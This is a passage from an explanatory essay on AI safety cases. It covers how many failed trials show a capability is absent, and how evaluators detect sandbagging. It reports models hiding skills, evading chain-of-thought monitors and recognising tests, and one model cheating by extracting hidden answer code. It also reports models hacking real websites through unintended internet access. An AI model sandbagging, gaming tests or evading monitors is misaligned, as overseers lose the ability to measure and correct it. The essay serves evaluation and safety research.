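For the third line of defence, RobotCorp instead assumed that the agent wrote code at least as well as its best reviewer, knew the whole review process and could spread an attack across many separate changes. The company no longer had to show that the agent was bad at scheming, but it had to show that its checks would work against such an agent. It had not yet gathered that evidence, and one of the planned checks, which looked for attacks assembled from several harmless-looking changes, had no standard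 precedent. The team therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls.

The study shares two authors with the earlier review and relies on its findings, so it does not independently confirm them. It does show the practical consequences of losing the inability argument. Barrett and colleagues say that a genuine inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to the many companies that build products on other developers' models. They doubt that such a case will remain possible for the most capable models, and cite the stealth and situational awareness of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The incident is better evidence of situational awareness than of stealth, because OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the agents before the break-in.

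## How many failed tests show that a capability is absent?

One successful attempt shows that a model can break into a practice network. Ten failures could mean that it can't, or that it succeeds one time in twenty and happened to fail all ten. More failures make a high success rate less plausible, but no number of failures can show that the rate is zero.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 10 of its attempts. The three successes show that Mythos Preview can attack a network of this kind, although a real network might have active defenders and the simulated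 one did not. It is less clear whether Opus 4.6's ten failures show that it cannot.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The model fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and fails n attempts in a row with probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 26 per cent, ten failures in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time. At any higher rate they would be rarer still. An evaluator who accepts a 5 per cent risk of error can therefore rule out rates above 26 per cent, but not rates below it. To find this upper bound for any number of failures, set the probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

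(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95 per cent. For n failures in n attempts, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have had no disasters with a new procedure, for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations could still have a death rate of nearly 3 per cent.

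The same formula gives the number of failures needed for a chosen bound:

| Upper bound on the success rate | Failures needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Opus 4.6's ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, which is not far below Mythos Preview's 30 per cent. The number of steps completed is more informative. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, so it was usually a long way from the end. But Mythos Preview averaged only 22 and still finished three times.

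The usual way of calculating error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem, doesn't work when a model fails every test. It estimates uncertainty from the observed success rate, so if a model fails all ten tests, the error bar has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to lack the capability. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this method with fewer than a few hundred data points.

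The probability that the true rate is below the 95 per cent bound depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent. Suppose a model either succeeds 1 per cent of the time or cannot do the task at all. An evaluator who thought these equally likely should still give the 1 per cent rate a 27 per cent chance after 100 straight failures. An evaluator who started at 90 per cent, because similar models had already done the task, should still give it a 77 per cent chance.

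### A test for a negative claim

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper hosted by the machine-learning conference ICML, treat a claim of inability as a one-sided statistical test. The developer chooses a threshold, p₀, which is the success rate at which the capability would become a concern, and an error rate, which is commonly 5 per cent. Evaluators run n independent trials and count the successes, k. They then calculate how likely a model with a success rate of exactly p₀ would be to succeed k times or fewer:

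P(k or fewer successes) = Σ C(n, i) × p₀ⁱ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding up the terms from i = 0 to i = k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials succeed. If the sum is 5 per cent or less, the developer can conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. With no successes, the sum reduces to (1 − p₀)ⁿ, the formula used to calculate the table.

The test starts from the assumption that the model is dangerous, just as reviewers of a safety case assume that a system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. It allows for some successes, but each one increases the number of trials needed. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the developer needs 29 trials if the model never succeeds and 46 if it succeeds once. "Incapable" here means that the model succeeds less often than the threshold, which is weaker than the word's ordinary meaning.

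A test can have too few trials to support the claim, whatever the result. A model with a 1 per cent success rate would fail 20 trials in a row 82 per cent of the time, so 20 failures cannot show that a model's rate is below 1 per cent. Even a large enough test may not clear a model whose rate is below the threshold. The smallest test for a 1 per cent threshold has 299 trials and permits no successes. A model with a true rate of 0.2 per cent would fail all 299 only 55 per cent of the time. A test's power is the probability that it correctly clears such a model, and a developer can raise it by running more trials and permitting a few successes.

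Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published results and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little data to support the policy claims that accompanied them. They inferred the thresholds from those claims, so a developer could dispute the finding by defending a different threshold. Developers often publish too little data for anyone to check their claims. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur (2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*) found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

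Testing sequentially can reduce the number of trials needed. After each trial, evaluators compare how well a safe success rate and a dangerous one explain the results so far, and stop once the evidence for either is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this takes up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Evaluators have to set the stopping rule in advance. If they run an ordinary test and keep adding trials until the model passes, the error rate will be higher than the 5 per cent they report.

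Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 capabilities, and evaluators test each one independently with a 5 per cent error rate. They will wrongly clear at least one capability 64 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each capability then gets an error rate of 0.25 per cent, and a 1 per cent threshold requires 597 failures instead of 299. The correction is unnecessary if the developer deploys the model only when it is cleared on all 20 tests, because a model at the threshold for even one capability would be deployed at most 5 per cent of the time.

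### A small success rate and a million attempts

The highest success rate a developer can accept depends on how many attempts the model will get. A developer would need 2,995 straight failures to rule out a success rate above 0.1 per cent, but a model with that rate would still succeed about 1,000 times in a million attempts. To expect no more than one success in a million attempts, the developer would have to bound the rate at one in a million, which takes about three million straight failures.

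This may be feasible for a quick test that a computer can score, but not for an attack simulation that takes hours, and certainly not for laboratory work with human volunteers. Kaur argues that for very rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. For more common harms, a test of ordinary size can be quite informative. If a model gave harmful output for 1 per cent of prompts, a set of 520 prompts would miss the problem only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

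Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information out of each test. A model may give a harmless answer to a request and still have a small chance of giving a harmful one. They measured this chance for each request in a small sample, then used the highest values to predict how high the chance would be for the worst request in a much larger set. If pᵢ is the chance for request i, the chance of at least one harmful answer to n requests is:

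1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is impressive for such a small sample, but an error that large could easily be the difference between an acceptable risk and an unacceptable one. The method also works best when evaluators can measure small probabilities with little computation. Jones and colleagues mostly read off the probability that the model assigned to particular words, and there is no comparable shortcut for a 32-step cyberattack.

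### What counts as a trial

The formulas assume independent trials, but evaluators often write many versions of the same task. If a model fails one version, it will probably fail the others too. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each task, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a model fails 100 trials made up of ten versions each of ten tasks. If ρ is 0.1, the trials count as about 53 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. If ρ is 1, they count as only ten, and the bound rises to 26 per cent. Kaur cautions that using this effective number in the formula for failures gives only an approximation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could make the error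 bars on popular tests more than three times as wide.

Trials are also dependent when a human expert tries to get a dangerous result out of a model and adapts each prompt to its last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts. By the formula above, one failed campaign rules out only success rates above 95 per cent.

One campaign can still be strong evidence if evaluators know how well the method works. They can find out by trying it on a model known to have the capability, called a positive control. In Kaur's example, the method gets a dangerous result from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A failure to get such a result is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, so an evaluator who began with even odds should be 90 per cent confident that the model is acceptable. In Kaur's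 comparison, a standard set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

### Failures on the wrong tasks

Thousands of independent failures can still mislead if the tasks are unlike those the model will meet in use. Mythos Preview initially failed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which targets technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The result was also soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

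Evaluators also limit how many tokens, or word fragments, a model can read and write during a test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that larger token budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and that newer models usually did better with them than older ones. A failure may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens. A capability limit measured with two million tokens doesn't apply to attackers who can afford a hundred million.

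Attackers can also choose what to attempt. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of computer system, and a model can break into exactly one of them, every time. Evaluators who test 100 kinds at random have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. They may correctly conclude that the average success rate is low, but an attacker who finds out which kind is vulnerable can use the model to break into it every time. Jones and colleagues don't address this problem because they assume that attackers don't adapt their requests to what has worked before.

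*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows mathematically that finite testing can support a claim about a model's average performance on tasks drawn at random from a known source. It also shows that testing from the outside generally cannot establish that a model follows a rule in every case, because all the exceptions may lie in the cases that nobody tried. The proof concerns models that look perfect but make hidden errors. The same reasoning applies to a model that looks incapable but has hidden successes.

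These limits help explain why *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. The statistical bound is valid only for one version of a model with a particular budget, set of tools and set of tasks. An inability argument has to cover what the model could do with the best methods an attacker might realistically find.

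### From failed tasks to a missing capability

Connecting the two requires a theory of which capabilities the harm depends on. Balesni and colleagues propose a capability graph for this purpose. Evaluators test each capability in the graph and combine the results into a probability for the capability at the top, as in the earlier example of the rogue agent.

Suppose the capability at the top is stealing a company's customer records. A thief has to get into the network, either through a software flaw or by tricking an employee, and then copy the records out without setting off an alarm. From the tests, evaluators estimate that the model has a 2 per cent chance of finding a flaw, a 5 per cent chance of tricking an employee and a 20 per cent chance of copying the records unnoticed. If these are independent, the overall chance is 1.4 per cent:

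(1 − 0.98 × 0.95) × 0.20 ≈ 0.014

Breaking a task down like this can also reduce the number of trials needed. If a model always fails the complete theft, evaluators would need thousands of attempts to distinguish a success rate of 0.1 per cent from zero. If the theft has three steps and the model succeeds at each one 10 per cent of the time, they could estimate each rate from a few hundred trials and multiply the three rates. Balesni and colleagues point to a method like this for tasks too hard for current models, and to a published critique of it. The estimate will be too low if the model can find a shortcut that avoids one of the steps.

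The procedure depends on three assumptions about coverage and realism. The first, *capability set completeness*, is that the graph leaves out nothing relevant. In the example, the evaluators forgot that a thief can buy a stolen password. If the model has a 50 per cent chance of doing that, the overall chance of theft is almost 11 per cent, not 1.4 per cent. More trials of the existing tasks would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Balesni and colleagues recommend putting substantial resources into finding such routes with a diverse group of experts, and updating the graph as research progresses.

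The second, *task suite completeness*, is that the tests leave no important gaps in the graph. Evaluators might find that a model cannot write a deceptive email and assume that it also cannot deceive someone by telephone. Balesni and colleagues warn that it is often unclear how well ability, or the lack of it, carries over between related tasks.

The third assumption, *task suite relevance*, is that the tasks are realistic enough for test results to predict what the model will do in use. Balesni and colleagues expect this to get harder as models take on more complex work, since evaluators cannot easily recreate a large organisation or a project that lasts for months. Some capabilities may appear only when a model interacts with millions of people and other AI systems. Larger and more varied sets of tasks would help, as would scrutiny by outside experts. A separate assumption is that the model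 performed close to its best, which is false if it deliberately underperformed.

Combining the 95 per cent upper bounds for every capability in the graph compounds their pessimism because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the rates are unlikely all to be as high as their bounds. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommend carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation. This is good advice for capabilities that are in the graph. Evaluators cannot use pessimistic figures for those capabilities to account for routes they left out.

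### A trial that found no significant difference

A similar problem affects studies of whether a model helps people. The laboratory trial mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks modelled on building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They got no protocols or technical help, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

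The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the models gave novices no help.

The data do not support that claim. The success rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

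The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI models and 40.4 per cent with them. They calculated afterwards that, with tasks this hard, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. It had a 27 per cent chance of missing even a tripling of the odds.

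Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result of a larger trial would. Other evidence also suggests some benefit. People with AI models got further in almost every stage of the work, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without.

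The trial is more useful as evidence against a large effect. A standard significance test checks whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that the models make no difference. A developer arguing for safety should instead try to reject the assumption that they provide a dangerous amount of uplift, as in the test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe. If the dangerous level were a fivefold increase in success on a typical task, an interval with an upper limit of 2.62 would be good evidence that these models were below it, but if it were a twofold increase, the trial would not show whether they were below it.

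*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise recommends reporting the size of an effect with a confidence interval, rather than just whether it is significant. It also sets the false-positive rate for announcing a new effect at 0.5 per cent instead of the usual 5 per cent. This reduces false discoveries but makes a trial of a given size more likely to miss real uplift. A safety case should therefore rely on the upper end of the interval, not on the absence of a significant result.

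The trial ran from June to August 2025 with models such as Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last few weeks. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling them. Hong and colleagues say that newer tools designed for biology make far fewer of these errors, and that people will probably get better at using AI models. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, so a developer could not use the trial alone to argue that a 2026 model gives novices little help.

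## How can evaluators know that a model did its best?

A model that fails a hacking test may be bad at hacking. It may also have failed because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time, which is called weak elicitation. Or it may have failed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Running more trials solves neither problem, because the model can keep failing for the same reason.

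Weak elicitation is the more ordinary of these problems. Balesni and colleagues think evaluators should probably use the best available scaffolding, look repeatedly for the model's mistakes and help it avoid them, and fine-tune it on correct examples where they can. Thorough elicitation is expensive, and evaluators cannot be sure when to stop, because other people will keep finding better methods. A developer can allow for this by estimating how much new methods have raised scores in the past and extrapolating from the measured score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the safety tests of a model released that September, treats its capability results as a lower bound for the same reason.

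Safety training can also hide ability, because a model gets no marks for a question it refuses to answer. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. Astra scored 63 per cent, below the 80 per cent threshold that OpenAI had set from experts' answers. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. An inability argument should use the higher figure, since a user who got round the refusals might get correct answers to all of those questions. Astra's ability could be higher still, because the 90 per cent does not account for any questions it got wrong on purpose.

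### Three answers to sandbagging

A model can sandbag without planning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that flawed training could cause sandbagging by accident, for example if a developer tried to erase dangerous knowledge but only suppressed it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on dangerous-capability tests to make it seem safer. Balesni and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside to focus on models that underperform for reasons of their own.

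A developer can argue that a model is not sandbagging on the grounds that the model is unable to, that monitoring would have revealed it, or that the developer has taken steps that prevent it.

The argument from inability relies on the tests of scheming reasoning described earlier. A model that cannot work out why it might benefit from hiding a skill is unlikely to hide one strategically. For some tests, however, this argument is circular. If a model fails a test of whether it can reason about deceiving an overseer, it may lack that ability, or it may have used that ability to fail on purpose. The developer cannot rule out the second explanation by saying that the model is unable to deceive overseers, because the test was meant to establish that.

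Balesni and colleagues therefore say that a developer cannot use this argument when testing the abilities that sandbagging requires. It can still support a hacking test, but only if the developer has another reason to trust the scheming tests. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked separate proof that the model had tried to pass its tests.

### What a monitor can catch

Evaluators can monitor for sandbagging by reading a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to fail. Balesni and colleagues thought this could work as long as any scheming reasoning was visible and not obfuscated.

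OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A monitoring model then checked their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's on a set of programming tasks. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also has access to the models' actions, caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on WMDP. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

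This greatly reduces what evaluators can learn when a monitor raises no alarm. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model failed a task on purpose, and the monitor never mistakes an honest failure for a deliberate one. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of deliberate failures and raises no alarm, their estimate falls to about 0.1 per cent. If it catches only 11 per cent, their estimate falls only to 9 per cent.

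A weak monitor may still be useful over a long test. Astra's drop in accuracy amounts to about 64 extra wrong answers on the 400 questions, and a monitor that caught a tenth of them would flag about six. Those flags could reveal the sandbagging if the monitor rarely flagged honest mistakes. A longer test would not help with the programming tasks, where the monitor caught nothing.

Two other changes in Astra help explain the result. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. Astra also needs less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without any, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6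 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI asked Astra to solve long mathematics problems in secret while doing a programming job, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. Astra therefore seems unable to conceal reasoning that it has to write down. This offers little reassurance about multiple-choice tests, because choosing a wrong answer on purpose takes hardly any reasoning.

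OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring. It adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both points are good reasons to doubt that Astra sandbagged in its real evaluations. But they concern what the model is inclined to do, so a developer who relies on them is arguing from alignment. Balesni and colleagues' monitoring argument instead requires a monitor that the model could not fool even if it tried.

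Sandbagging casts doubt only on low scores. OpenAI found that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which a model cannot reach by doing badly. It also found that Astra was below "High" in AI self-improvement and below "Critical" in biology, and those findings are more reliable if Astra did its best.

Monitoring may become even harder. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI used a design called a looped Transformer in Astra. They worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people could not read at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

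### Training a model to do its best

The main proposal for preventing sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on correct solutions to some tasks, then test it on other tasks of the same kind. The training rewards the model for producing correct solutions, so a model that was hiding the skill should start using it, including on the new tasks. A handful of examples cannot teach a model much chemistry, so if its chemistry score jumps after this training, it probably already had the ability.

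According to Balesni and colleagues, this works only if the model cannot resist the training. In theory, a model could manipulate how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking, but this may be far beyond current systems.

The demonstrations used for training must come from a source at least as capable as the model would be if it tried. If evaluators collected them from a model that was sandbagging, they would be training for mediocre performance. Good demonstrations will also get harder to find as models become more capable than the people who write them.

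The demonstrations must also suit the model. Some physics problems can be solved by deriving an exact answer or by running a simulation. If a model is much better at simulation but every demonstration uses derivation, the training will push it towards its weaker method, and the test will understate what it can do.

Finally, the test tasks have to match the training tasks. Evaluators can easily ensure this for multiple-choice questions by randomly splitting one set into training and test questions. In a long hacking task, however, each action affects what the model sees next, so the model soon reaches situations that no demonstration covered. An advanced model might notice the difference, perhaps by recognising its own writing, and go back to underperforming. Balesni and colleagues consider it an open question whether models could do this.

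They also suggest testing a series of models whose general ability increases in regular steps. If three successive models score 20, 30 and 40 per cent on a hacking test, and a fourth that is better at everything else scores 25 per cent, evaluators should investigate. The comparison is informative only if hacking ability grows predictably and the models differ mainly in their size or the computing power behind them. A sudden jump in ability could also produce a model that is good at sandbagging before evaluators have methods that work on it.

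### Experiments with models that hide skills

To find out whether these methods work, researchers train models to hide a skill and then try to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 with "password-locked" models, which imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could use the password to confirm that the skill was still there. Reinforcement learning largely recovered the hidden skills in that study, as Jang, Falck and colleagues note in *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

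Taylor and colleagues describe a more demanding experiment that the UK AI Security Institute later ran with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. It gave some models odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to mislead investigators. A blue team then tried to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

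In the first round, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The honest model it suspected most was a copy of the weak model it was using as a trusted reference. The red team had padded the copy to look larger, and the blue team expected a larger model to do better, so ordinary failures looked deliberate.

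The probes had correctly pointed to Cedar, but the blue team did not rely on them, partly because harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) likewise reports that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

In the second round, the blue team had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct demonstration of a task by a stronger model. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Oak, the other sandbagger, was deliberately underperforming on hacking exercises, and the team never trained it on a demonstration of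 one. The researchers later found that a single demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

Training on one demonstration brought out all the ability the two sandbaggers were hiding. It was less reliable for identifying them, because honest models sometimes improved too, including one that gained 10 points on a difficult science test. This matters less for an inability argument than for an investigation, because the developer needs to know how capable the model is, whether or not it was hiding anything. The developer can use the score after training. That score may be too high, since Oak gained far more from the demonstration than the 13 points it gained from its password, but overestimating the model's ability is safer than underestimating it.

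The demonstration had to come from the right kind of task. Training on other tasks exposed Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but did not work on a model that hid one skill. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing. A developer therefore needs good demonstrations for every dangerous capability in the safety case, but people may be unwilling or unable to provide any for some capabilities, such as building a weapon.

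Taylor and colleagues warn that the abilities of password-locked models may be easier to elicit than those of models that sandbag because of their own goals. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. The experiment had only one blue team and a few models, so it cannot provide a general detection rate. It is good evidence that skilled investigators can miss sandbagging, and more tentative evidence that fine-tuning can remove it.

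In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered hidden skills by adjusting a model's internal activity without retraining it. Across eleven password-locked models, the method closed 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. An adjustment based on school science questions also brought out hidden hazardous knowledge, which could help when evaluators have no safe demonstrations of a dangerous task. But the right adjustment depended on how the model had come to sandbag, and evaluators who suspect a real model of sandbagging may not know how it began.

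Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform on biosecurity and AI research tasks, and further reinforcement learning failed to recover the models' skills. The models avoided the approaches that work, so the training had no successes to reward. Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly recovered the skills, and monitors could detect the underperforming models.

Their biosecurity experiment imitated the method OpenAI had used to estimate the worst that attackers could do with gpt-oss. A developer who relies on reinforcement learning alone now needs some reason to think that the model cooperated, although the result does not suggest that gpt-oss resisted its training. A useful check would be to train a copy of the model to hide a harmless skill, then see whether the evaluators' methods recover it. Kaur recommends positive controls, which use the same idea.

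### Models that recognise tests

Password-locked models are trained to underperform unless they see a password. A model that deliberately underperformed without being trained to would have to recognise tests in order to do badly only on them. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported in September 2025 that a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over an experimental training run.

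Apollo also tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At high reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it was in an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. OpenAI found a lower rate, 9.6 per cent, when Astra continued real programming tasks from OpenAI staff in a simulated workspace. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76 per cent.

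These figures count only what the models wrote. Astra might recognise a test without mentioning it, or suspect a test when the work is real. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

A model can know that it is being tested and still try its hardest, as it can in most hacking exercises, which are obviously exercises. Knowing this does more damage to tests of alignment, which often depend on the model believing that its actions have real consequences. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. For capability tests, it mainly weakens one argument that a model is not sandbagging, because a developer can no longer assume that the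 model would not know when to underperform.

### When a model cheats

A test can also be hard to interpret because the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

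The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, although the longest tasks in the test take a person about a day. The interval for the middle figure is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

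A safety case should not use 11.3 hours as an upper limit on what Sol can do, because that figure counts cheating attempts as failures. Counting them this way is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how much honest work the model will complete. In an inability argument, it means assuming that Sol could not have done those tasks properly, but METR knows only that it didn't. The 270-hour figure rests on the opposite assumption, that Sol could have done every task on which it cheated. To learn more, evaluators would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

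Cheating by exploiting a fault in the test environment is a kind of hacking, so it is also evidence of ability. A developer should not record it only as a failed programming task. If the safety case claims that the model cannot escape from a restricted environment, a successful exploit may be the most important result of the test.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Relying on other evidence when one kind fails is sensible, and it can support a claim with a wide margin of safety. It would be much less convincing for a model near the threshold, because that model could be an exception to the trend and the other tests may have had similar problems. OpenAI had to review and approve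 METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI could catch Sol cheating and concealing its mistakes, it would probably also catch worse behaviour. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

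Astra, which came out less than three months later, fits that description. On a set of especially difficult hacking tasks, OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 per cent of attempts, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, and its training penalised cheating. But Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning reveals, so its never attacking the target is weaker evidence than the same result from Sol would have been.

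## How long does an inability argument last, and where has it already failed?

Evaluators test a model over a few days or weeks, with the tools and instructions they have at the time. People may then use the model for years. An inability argument that was sound at first can fail later, even if the developer never trains another model.

### How an old model gains abilities

People often get better at using an existing model. Clymer and colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting, which substantially improved what language models could do. They expect more discoveries like this, and think a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task.

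Fine-tuning can add knowledge that the model lacked when the developer tested it. A model can also learn without further training if it keeps a memory. An agent that fails to break into a company's network on its first day may have learned by its hundredth which servers matter, who approves changes and which of its earlier attempts came closest.

The model's access can also widen, sometimes without anyone intending it to. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report of the same name, describes an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. In three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests.

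### How long should a case last?

A developer can limit this problem by giving its safety case an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues propose requiring a new assessment to extend the deployment window, as the nuclear industry does to renew a certificate. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case in the meantime, and regulators to revoke approval if new evidence undermines the case.

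The right length for the window depends on how far the model is from the dangerous level and how quickly people are improving it. If its ability grows by regular doublings, the calculation is:

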